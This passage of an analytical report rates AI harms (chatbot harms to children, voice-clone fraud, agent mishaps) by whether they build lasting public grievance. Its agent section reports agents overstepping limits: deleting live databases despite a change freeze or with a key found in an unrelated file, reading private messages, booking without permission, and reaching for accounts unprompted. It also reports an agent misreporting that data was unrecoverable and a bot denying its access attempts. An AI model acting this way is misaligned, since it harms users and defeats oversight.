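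The same few lawyers bring many of the cases, so each new client lets them retell the earlier ones. A lawyer from the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five cases that Character.AI settled in January. The center and a second organization, Tech Justice Law, filed a group of suits against OpenAI in November 2025 and also represent the Habibs. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habibs' suit along with two others and put the father's words at the top of its press release.

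Companies can interrupt the process by settling, which avoids weeks of trial testimony, but they can't easily settle with families who have not sued yet.

### Grok and sexual images of minors

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these figures from a sample. Its definition of sexualized images included people in underwear or swimwear, so the images were not necessarily all illegal.

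The images disgusted people across the usual political lines. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, collected open-ended comments about AI companies. Opinions of Grok mostly followed opinions of Musk, but comments on the images were more viscerally negative than anything else in the survey. These comments show how strongly some people reacted at the time, but not how many felt that way or for how long.

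Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X. The British government also brought into force a provision, passed by Parliament in 2025, that makes it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. In the United States, Congress had made it a crime in May 2025 to publish such images, real or AI-generated. The scandal therefore mainly sped up or tested existing laws, which fits John Kingdon's view that an event opens a policy window most easily when a proposal is ready.

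AI's role in these images is clear, but fewer victims and parents have become publicly known than in the suicide cases. News outlets can't show sexual images of children, and a parent who comes forward risks drawing more attention to the pictures. One exception is a girl in Westfield, New Jersey, who campaigned after classmates shared fake nudes. Most of the children in Grok's images remain anonymous.

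### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old half-brother, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging conversations about gun violence.

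OpenAI doesn't dispute that it considered telling the police. It decided that the conversations didn't show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to its statement in CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026). The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

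Other parts of the story are still allegations. British Columbia claims that OpenAI's reviewers considered the user a credible threat and recommended a referral to the authorities, and that the company's leaders refused. Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, chemat în judecată de familiile victimelor atacului armat din Canada* reports that families made similar claims in their own suits, based largely on what employees told *The Wall Street Journal*. The plaintiffs also say ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent ideas. The public can't judge that claim yet, because OpenAI has given the conversations only to the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province has asked for them.

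The litigation has kept growing for months after the attack. Families filed seven suits in San Francisco in April. In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more after OpenAI left a mediation process, according to Eby in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month and wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school. If the court orders the company to release the conversations, the case could return to the front pages long after the attack.

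Tumbler Ridge only partly fits this incident type because the children were victims of a chatbot user, not users themselves. An armed attacker is also a much more obvious cause of death than a company's failure to make a phone call. But people at the company had read the warning signs and discussed what to do about them, which adds a grievance that the suicide cases mostly lack.

### The message test with 1,063 Americans

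Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which AI dangers might move people to act. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, the danger that AI wipes out humanity).

Respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, while an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important. Each person saw each message about three times.

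Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, so the subject seems to matter more than the wording. Messages about children also ranked second among people without children.

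Trippenbach and colleagues show the scores in charts, but in the text they mainly describe the order and don't state how large the gaps are. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret because the scores are relative, so one of the 18 messages would rank first even if all of them bored everyone. They also overstate the result in the abstract, where they call existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. Later in the paper, they report that it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

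The study was designed to find useful campaign messages, and some of its authors work for organizations that want the public to press for AI regulation. That doesn't invalidate the ranking, but it explains why the survey measured what people said would make them act. The study didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or resurvey respondents a month later. A message about a child might produce more signatures at first than one about extinction but be forgotten just as quickly.

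The accompanying focus groups give one reason to expect concern about harm to children to last longer than its second place suggests. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. When they talked about children, they repeatedly mentioned the Setzer and Raine cases. The Setzer lawsuit was a year old by then, so at least some people still remembered it, though the Raine lawsuit was only two months old.

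### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to roughly 1.2 million people a week.

That estimate shows that ChatGPT regularly talks to people for whom a bad answer could be dangerous, so even a low failure rate could affect many of them. It does not measure harm, because some of those people were suicidal before they opened the app and some may have found help there. It also covers users of all ages and depends on OpenAI's own methods of detecting distress.

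Research on whether chatbots cause such harm is at an early stage. In a four-week experiment with 981 adults, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Studies of companion chatbots have the same weakness. None of these studies can show what would have happened to a particular teenager without the chatbot, and an experiment that exposed suicidal children to a harmful chatbot would be unethical.

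The companies use this uncertainty to defend themselves. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and bypassed its safeguards. It also said that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had a history of depression and took medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer replied that ChatGPT had still supported his plans. Character.AI tried to have some claims dismissed on free-speech grounds, reportedly without success. Google says it did not help develop Character.AI's products and that its own search features show crisis hotline numbers.

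The strength of the link to AI varies a lot from case to case:

| Case | What connects it to AI | Main rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Raine | Months of conversations with ChatGPT | Earlier depression, medication and misuse, according to OpenAI |
| Mathias Habib | Three months of conversations; his family says police called them a contributing factor | No court has tested the family's account |
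| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police | A person planned and carried out the attack |
| Grok's images | The chatbot made the images itself | None for the images, though users asked for them |

Parents who follow the news may be alarmed by much less evidence than a court needs to find that the company's product caused the death. If a child tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and no adult finds out, many people will consider that a failure even if the child might have died anyway. OpenAI's defense may help in court, but it may also make the company look worse to the public because it blames a dead teenager.

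### The precedent of social media

Concern about teenagers and social media has grown for years while scientists have continued to argue about causes. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who said social media has a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 24% in 2018 to 32% in 2022 and 48% in 2024. Pew used a different survey panel in 2018, so the rise since 2022 is the more reliable part of the trend.

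The series hasn't peaked and then declined, so the formula for the share of a rise retained doesn't apply. No single disaster produced the change. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected girls, and lawsuits and hearings followed. Many teenagers could also compare the accusations with what they saw on their own phones. But the series measures whether teenagers think social media harms their peers, and only 14% in 2024 thought it harmed them personally. Adults' concern may have changed differently.

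The legal consequences came late and were large. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, notes that the March verdicts don't settle the scientific debate. Concern about chatbots could likewise last for a decade without proof that they cause suicides.

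Lawsuits against chatbot companies reuse the argument that won in Los Angeles, where plaintiffs blamed features that social media companies had designed, such as endless scrolling, instead of what other users had posted. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications* (Dupré, 2026) explains that the chatbot suits target human-like design. Chatbot companies may also have fewer defenses. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what their users write, but courts have refused to apply it to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

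Concern about chatbots may not change behavior, since most teenagers kept using social media while their opinion of it got worse. Chatbots also help with homework, and 64% of American teenagers used them in 2025, so parents may want safer chatbots more than they want fewer of them.

### Does the concern extend to AI in general?

The Habib case shows that this concern can be narrow. Mathias's father said in his statement that AI benefits humanity and will help cure cancer, but he objects to it talking to children. The 12 bans in New York's law also apply only to minors, although the law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, judging by the definition in The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. A parent who believes such laws have solved the problem may stop worrying without having thought about escaped agents or biological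 weapons.

Some evidence suggests that this concern spreads to AI regulation more broadly. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches about the Raine case. They had not risen comparably after the 2023 statement on extinction risk or that year's international AI summit. However, the data end a few weeks after the rise, and people who searched for regulation may have been thinking only of rules to protect children.

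People who worry about one AI danger also tend to worry about others. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 possible problems with AI and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. This doesn't show that a story about a child would make people more worried about an AI-assisted attack, because some people may be more anxious about everything or dislike technology companies.

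Campaigners are trying to connect harm to children with larger AI dangers. Engagious recommends a message that moves from current problems, including harm to children, to the Hugging Face break-in and then to catastrophe. British Columbia's attorney general has argued that AI executives know their technology is dangerous because some of them have called for a slowdown. Trippenbach and colleagues think that testing and audit rules written to prevent suicides could later help control larger dangers, but they warn that the effort might stop at age limits.

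Chatbot harm to children has kept lawyers and legislators busy for two years, but it has not yet made AI a top concern for most Americans. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 19 months after Garcia sued, hardly any Americans named AI as the country's top problem. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked, but it still ranked only 30th of 40 in March. Jobs and data centers may have contributed more to that rise than chatbots did.

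### Ratings for chatbot harm to children

The ratings are for a series of cases like those of Setzer, Raine and Habib, in which a child dies after long conversations with a chatbot and the family goes public.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 2 | The best-known suits allege about one child's death a year |
| Visibility | 4 | Parents speak and transcripts are easy to quote, but the harm happens in private |
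| Attributability | 4 | AI's involvement is clear from the first reports, but its causal role is disputed |
| Victim profile | 5 | The victims are named children whom almost everyone considers blameless |

The arithmetic mean is (2 + 4 + 4 + 5) ÷ 4 = 3.75, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of 160, or about 3.6. Scale is the rating most open to challenge. Counting the Tumbler Ridge deaths would raise it to 3 and the means to 4.0 and 3.9, but attributability should then drop to 3, lowering the means to 3.75 and 3.7. The ratings leave out the steady supply of new cases, which may be the main reason this type has held attention for so long.

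## Can voice-clone and deepfake fraud build a lasting grievance?

Voice-clone and deepfake fraud has cheated far more people than the chatbot lawsuits involve, but none of its victims is as well known as Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine. People also usually blame someone other than an AI company for the losses. Still, years of complaints about robocalls, a similar nuisance, eventually led to a law, so this kind of grievance can have consequences without a disaster.

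### What the victims see and hear

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man put a voice on the line that sounded like her 37-year-old daughter having a panic attack. He said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter after she saw something she wasn't supposed to, according to *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026). Good Morning America reports that the caller told Del Mastro to wire $5,400 to several places in Mexico. She sent money before trying her daughter's phone, which her daughter answered right away from work.

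Quigley's headline treats the use of AI as a fact, while CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* reports only that Del Mastro suspects it. Such uncertainty is common. Criminals were impersonating relatives in trouble long before AI could copy a voice, and a frightened parent may not need much convincing. The Straits Times' *'20 minutes of terror'* reports that a manager at a security company told AFP a distressed voice may only have to sound believable for a few seconds. Unless someone records the call, nobody can check afterwards whether the voice was a clone or a real person.

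The victim in the best-known case of faked video was a company. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. He was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, according to Dezeen. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, and learned of the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Fortune (2024) puts the loss at $25.6 million.

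The South China Morning Post reports that Hong Kong police had never seen a fake video conference used this way. They announced the case in February without naming the victim, and Arup identified itself only in May. The company confirmed the criminals had used fake voices and images, so AI's role is much clearer than in the Del Mastro case. But Arup also said its financial stability and operations were unaffected, which left little reason for anyone outside the company to stay upset.

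Private investors are more likely to see a fake video of a celebrity or other trusted public figure recommending an investment club. Those who join watch their supposed profits grow on a fake trading site. Many discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw the money and the site demands taxes and fees first. By then they may have no reason to think about the video that drew them in.

### How much of the loss involves AI?

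The newest official count is in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. The total therefore leaves out victims who never suspected AI, and could include people who lost money on a bogus AI trading program that used no AI. The category is also new, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

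Calls that imitate a relative's voice account for very little of the AI-related losses. Investment scams took $632 million, while "distress" scams, which include these calls, took just over $5 million. CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* describes the $5 million as losses to AI-assisted scams, but it is unclear from the FBI's wording whether the figure also includes distress calls made without AI.

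The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects a broader set of reports. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion a year earlier, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress. These totals don't separate out fraud that used AI, and they can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3.

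| Losses | Amount | How the figure treats AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related complaints, 2025 (FBI) | $893 million | Counts complaints that mention AI |
| Imposter scams, 2025 (FTC) | $3.5 billion | No separate figure for AI |
| All reported fraud, 2025 (FTC) | $15.9 billion | No separate figure for AI |
| AI-enabled fraud, 2025 (Consumer Federation of America) | $6.3 billion | Estimate that allows for unreported losses |

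The last figure, $6.3 billion, comes from *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, a press release by the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group. It says AI-enabled fraud was "measured for the first time this year". But $6.3 billion is about seven times the FBI's count, and $148 billion is about seven times the FBI's total for all internet crime, so the group seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same number. That assumes people who mention AI are as likely to report a fraud as everyone else, which nobody has shown.

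### Why thousands of losses don't become an event

The FBI's count averages about 61 AI-related complaints a day. Each is a disaster for one household and at most a local news story. Even the victims who reach Congress tend to tell similar stories. In *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Schildhorn, 2023), a Philadelphia lawyer described a 2020 call in what he took to be his son's voice. Also in 2023, a mother told another Senate panel about a fake kidnapping, Courthouse News reports. Del Mastro testified in July 2026, at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). Senators who sit through all three accounts can see a pattern, but most people probably haven't heard any of them.

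Many victims stay silent. Liz Benz, a mother in Buffalo who believed for 20 minutes that someone was holding her teenage son hostage, went public and heard from many others, many of whom wanted to remain anonymous because they were ashamed. Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, according to research cited by the FTC. After allowing for unreported cases, the agency estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, more than 15 times what they reported.

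The victims' age also affects who is likely to care. People over 60 made 14% of the AI-related complaints in the FBI's data but suffered 39% of the losses, averaging about $112,000 per complaint. They aren't necessarily easier to fool. The FTC found that in 2023 they were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud of any kind, though they often lost more when they did. But the stereotype of the confused grandparent lets younger people believe they wouldn't be fooled.

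People who do complain can blame several others before AI. The first is the criminal, who is often abroad and unknown. Next come the bank that sent the money, the phone company that connected the call and the social network that ran the advertisement. Most of the remedies proposed at the July hearing, as summarized by LeadingAge, concern these companies or the government's own coordination. Two senators wrote to nine leading AI companies that day, but they asked about older people's use of chatbot companions.

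Some politicians are trying to move AI up the list. Senator Maggie Hassan has pressed companies that sell voice-cloning tools to stop scammers from exploiting them. Her letter, quoted by the Joint Economic Committee, cites investigations that found few safeguards against copying a voice without permission. But the usual advice to families, given in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), is to agree on a secret word. The advice is sensible, but it makes families responsible for preventing the fraud. A family that forgot to choose a word may blame itself, just as some workers in focus groups on AI thought retraining was their own responsibility.

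### Wide experience, little measured worry

In a survey by the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, 62% of Americans surveyed had experienced financial fraud in the past three years or knew someone who had (Agostino, 2026, *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*). This figure covers every kind of financial fraud, with or without AI, and a single survey can't show whether the share is rising.

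Complaint data show rising fraud losses, but they don't measure how worried people are. Reported losses to imposter scams nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025. Among people who reported a fraud to the FTC, the share who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. More convincing scams could explain the higher share, but so could a change in who reports fraud.

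The closest evidence measures worry about the misuse of AI in general. More people in Quinnipiac University's September poll worried about misuse than about autonomous agents, but few in the Carnegie Mellon survey mentioned it without prompting. Concern about AI crime may therefore be widespread but not very salient, much like concern about AI as a whole. The chairman of the Senate aging committee says scams are one of the biggest issues he hears about from older people (Scott (2026), in *Chairman’s Opening Remarks*), although people with that problem are the most likely to raise it with him.

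### What robocalls show about slow grievances

Robocalls, automated calls that usually play a recorded message, annoyed Americans for years, though no single call became famous. The FTC received more than 7 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal 2017. In December 2019 Congress almost unanimously passed the TRACED Act against illegal robocalls. Hardly anyone wanted to defend the callers, and lawmakers got robocalls themselves.

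The law increased fines and gave regulators more time to act. It also required phone companies to adopt a system for checking caller ID. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature to vouch for the number, and the company that delivers the call verifies it. An official tracing process follows illegal calls back to the firm that let them into the American network. The FTC has relied on such tracing to send warning letters to more than 30 internet phone companies.

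Complaints had fallen to about 2.6 million by fiscal 2025. The law may explain some of the drop, but many people have also stopped answering unknown numbers or given up complaining. In April 2026 the FTC's chairman told senators that robocalls were still a growing threat, driven partly by AI and foreign scammers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers* (2026). Caller-ID checks can't detect that a caller is lying or that a voice is fake, because a valid signature verifies only the phone number.

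The comparison with robocalls suggests that AI fraud is more likely to lead to a law than to keep the public concerned about AI. Robocalls reached almost everybody, several times a week for some people, while AI fraud seriously harms a much smaller group. Everyone could also recognize a robocall, whereas voice-clone fraud works only if the victim doesn't recognize the clone. And people were angry at the callers and phone companies but directed little anger at the makers of automatic dialing equipment. Voice-clone fraud could likewise lead to stricter rules for banks and phone companies without changing opinions of AI much.

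Congress has not settled who should be in charge of fighting scams. At least 13 federal agencies work on the problem, largely independently of each other, according to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026). Bills from December 2025 and June 2026 would create a national strategy and a single website for reports. Better reporting could strengthen the grievance in time, because some of the victims who now stay silent would be counted, and journalists and campaigners could use the total.

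### Could one incident change this?

A large number of cloned-voice calls at once would be the most direct route to a lasting grievance. If 5,000 parents in one city heard their children crying for help on the same afternoon, they would jam the emergency lines and compare notes within the hour. Some would have voicemails to play on the news. Few people would doubt that AI was involved, because no gang has enough actors to imitate thousands of specific children.

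A smaller version happened in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in robocalls also covered AI voices. The episode shows that simultaneous calls can get an official response much faster than scattered ones, though the regulator could move that quickly because it already had a law it could apply. Nobody lost savings to the calls, so the episode is poor evidence that people would stay worried.

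A bank run set off by a fake video would do more financial damage. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a single day in March 2023, without any deepfake, after the bank announced large losses. A convincing fake video of a chief executive admitting to such losses might start a similar run. But a run is most likely to succeed against a bank that is already weak, and investigators would report that weakness. Most depositors would get their money back through deposit insurance. The public might remember the run as a banking scandal, much as it might blame nervous traders for a market panic that followed a faked image.

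A death could matter more than either. Benz's caller told her to bring cash to a nearby Walmart. If a frightened parent were killed at such a meeting, the whole country could know the victim's name, but the killer would still be the obvious person to blame.

### How the fraud scores

These ratings are for a year of voice-clone and deepfake fraud.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
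| Scale | 3 | Close to $1 billion a year in reported AI-related losses |
| Visibility | 2 | Each story is easy to understand, but the losses are scattered and most calls leave no recording |
| Attributability | 3 | People accept that AI helps scammers, but often can't tell whether it did in a given case |
| Victim profile | 3 | Sympathetic people, mostly anonymous and sometimes blamed for being fooled |

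The arithmetic mean is (3 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.75, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of 54, or about 2.7. Scale is the least certain rating. The Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion would justify a 4, which would raise the arithmetic mean to 3.0. The $5 million in distress scams alone would justify only a 1, which would lower it to 2.25.

The imagined afternoon of 5,000 calls would score only 1 for scale, because the total loss would be $27 million even if every family paid $5,400. But it could score 4 each for visibility, attributability and victim profile, which would give it an arithmetic mean of 3.25 and a geometric mean of 2.8. That afternoon could therefore hold public attention better than a year of fraud that costs more than 30 times as much.

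## What if an AI agent causes costly or physical damage?

An AI agent can do damage that nobody intended, unlike voice-clone fraud, in which a criminal uses AI to cause harm. This can happen in ordinary use because the user has given the agent permission to delete files, spend money or operate equipment. Most of the losses so far have been data, which the owners often got back.

### Deleted databases

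In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025), the agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards, and Lemkin soon described the episode as a step on a long journey. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists five news reports about it, all from 2025. That count depends on how thoroughly contributors searched, but these reports give no sign that the story returned to the news.

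A deletion in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, affected more people. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working on a test copy of the system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, and that by Saturday morning rental firms had no record of their bookings. They rebuilt reservations from payment logs and emails. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

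Crane's post about the deletion had 6 million views within three days. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. Many readers blamed Crane instead, and the headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, repeats their view that it was entirely his fault.

Amazon's cloud division also denied that AI was to blame for a 13-hour interruption to one of its services in parts of mainland China. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a security vendor's list of such cases, says the company blamed a failure of access control. The AI and the access controls can both be at fault, since an agent can delete only what somebody has given it access to, and this makes it easy to blame the user or the employer.

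Repeated crashes of Teslas on Autopilot eventually shifted some of the blame from drivers to the company, but repeated deletions by AI agents have not yet shifted blame from users to the agents' developers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted two and a half years of an education site's data in March 2026, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes similar losses that several developers reported in July. Yet when Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes that September, Reddit users agreed that the user was to blame, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). People who know less about backups and permissions than Reddit's programmers may be more forgiving of the user.

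### Agents that read messages and spend money

People downloaded Meta's consumer AI agent, Muse, more than 10 million times in the weeks after its launch in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never knowingly connected to it. Another employee received two bank balances that weren't his. Reuters couldn't establish whether these belonged to a real person or Muse had made them up.

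Reuters and staff at Signal then showed that Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, though not on an iPhone. The testers had asked it to, so their tests don't measure how often it reads messages unprompted.

The known financial losses are small. A Meta employee reported that Muse, the company's AI agent, booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. A tester said it had signed up his dog for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. Meta called the cases "isolated incidents", and its terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, blamed Meta for releasing Muse.

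NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two Grok Bots, office assistants from Elon Musk's company xAI, made 31 unrequested attempts in five days to reach employees' email, calendars and other accounts. The case made news on November 17 but apparently caused no damage. NewCore sells a gateway that holds such requests for approval, and it says the gateway stopped all of them. One employee had declined the bot's offers of regular check-ins four times, and the bot tried every connected application the next morning. xAI said the check-ins were a built-in feature. It has added a way to turn them off but leaves them on by default. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports a more harmful case from October, when an executive found that Grok Bot had posted his banking information in a company chat channel.

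Both stories were still in the news in late November, but that is too soon to judge how long they will last. The Daily Caller News Foundation covered them together with the attack on Hugging Face, so minor incidents can get a second round of attention as examples of a trend. It also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compares an agent's maker to the owner of a dog that bites someone. Ordinary users may find this comparison more persuasive than programmers do. But about a quarter of people with Muse accounts use it every day, and they have its usefulness to weigh against their annoyance.

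### Seventy days to disclosure

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger listed 59 incidents as of October 30, 2026, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in only 12%.

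The firm has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous and companies look secretive. The ledger also mixes escapes from tests with failures in ordinary use. A laboratory that discovers an escape can investigate privately before announcing it, while Crane publicly disclosed what happened to his database within a day or so. The 70-day figure may therefore be a poor estimate for deployed agents. Enkrypt AI, which publishes a competing list called the *Agent Incident Registry*, argues that counts are meaningless if they combine real harm with researchers' demonstrations of what an agent could do. Ledgers of public reports also can't include incidents that companies never disclose.

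Late disclosure makes an incident less visible, because there may be nothing left to film by day 70. It also gives the company ten weeks to shape the story. Partial disclosure mainly makes the incident harder to attribute to the AI, because "somebody set it up wrong" remains plausible when nobody outside the company knows which model acted or why.

Delay can also anger people in itself, as it did when they learned that OpenAI had not told the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But that anger depended on eight deaths, and a deleted database is unlikely to provoke it.

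Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, that would require participants to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Such records might help investigators. In a survey of 600 corporate security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix, 79% said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). The survey also linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident at 95% of the companies, but that figure includes trivial cases.

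### Deaths and injuries from robots

Industrial robots have killed people since 1979, when a robot arm struck Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in the federal census of fatal work injuries, an average of one every seven or eight months. In 78% of these deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

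Nathan Sanders and colleagues (2024) studied serious injuries using the reports that employers must send to federal safety regulators after an amputation or a hospital admission. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 that caused 93 injuries. Both studies identified robots by searching written descriptions, so they probably missed some cases. Most of the machines were fixed arms repeating programmed movements, so the totals are weak evidence of how dangerous a robot controlled by an AI agent would be.

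The best-known allegation about the danger of humanoid robots involves no injury. In November 2025, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI sued the company, alleging that its humanoids were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance. In another 2025 lawsuit, a worker sought $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc, alleging that a conventional factory robot arm had knocked him unconscious in 2023.

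In warehouses, the pace of work may matter more than collisions. A study of Amazon warehouses by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found about 40% fewer severe injuries at sites with robots, but 77% more less-severe injuries. The robots took over some dangerous tasks and left people with faster, more repetitive work, which can cause injuries such as strained shoulders that a photograph can't link to a robot.

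### Why deaths at work stay local

Workplace deaths of every kind get little national attention. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 in the United States in 2023, more than 14 a day. Most happen one at a time on private property, where the employer usually gives the first account. People also tend to see danger as part of some jobs, much as the psychometric model would predict for a risk that seems voluntary.

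The law also limits news coverage of workplace injuries and deaths by preventing many lawsuits. In the United States, workers' compensation pays injured workers or their families without proof of fault, but in exchange it usually stops them from suing the employer. They can sue the robot's manufacturer, as Robert Williams's family did, but many deaths never lead to a trial. The chatbot cases, by contrast, have stayed in the news for two years because of trials and parents' testimony.

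One robot death did make news around the world, in 2015, when a robot crushed a 22-year-old contractor at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. Volkswagen blamed human error. The death drew attention partly because a *Financial Times* journalist who tweeted about it was named Sarah O'Connor, almost the name of the heroine of *The Terminator*. People recognized the connection to the film at once, but it gave them no reason to follow the investigation.

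### What happened after the 737 MAX crashes

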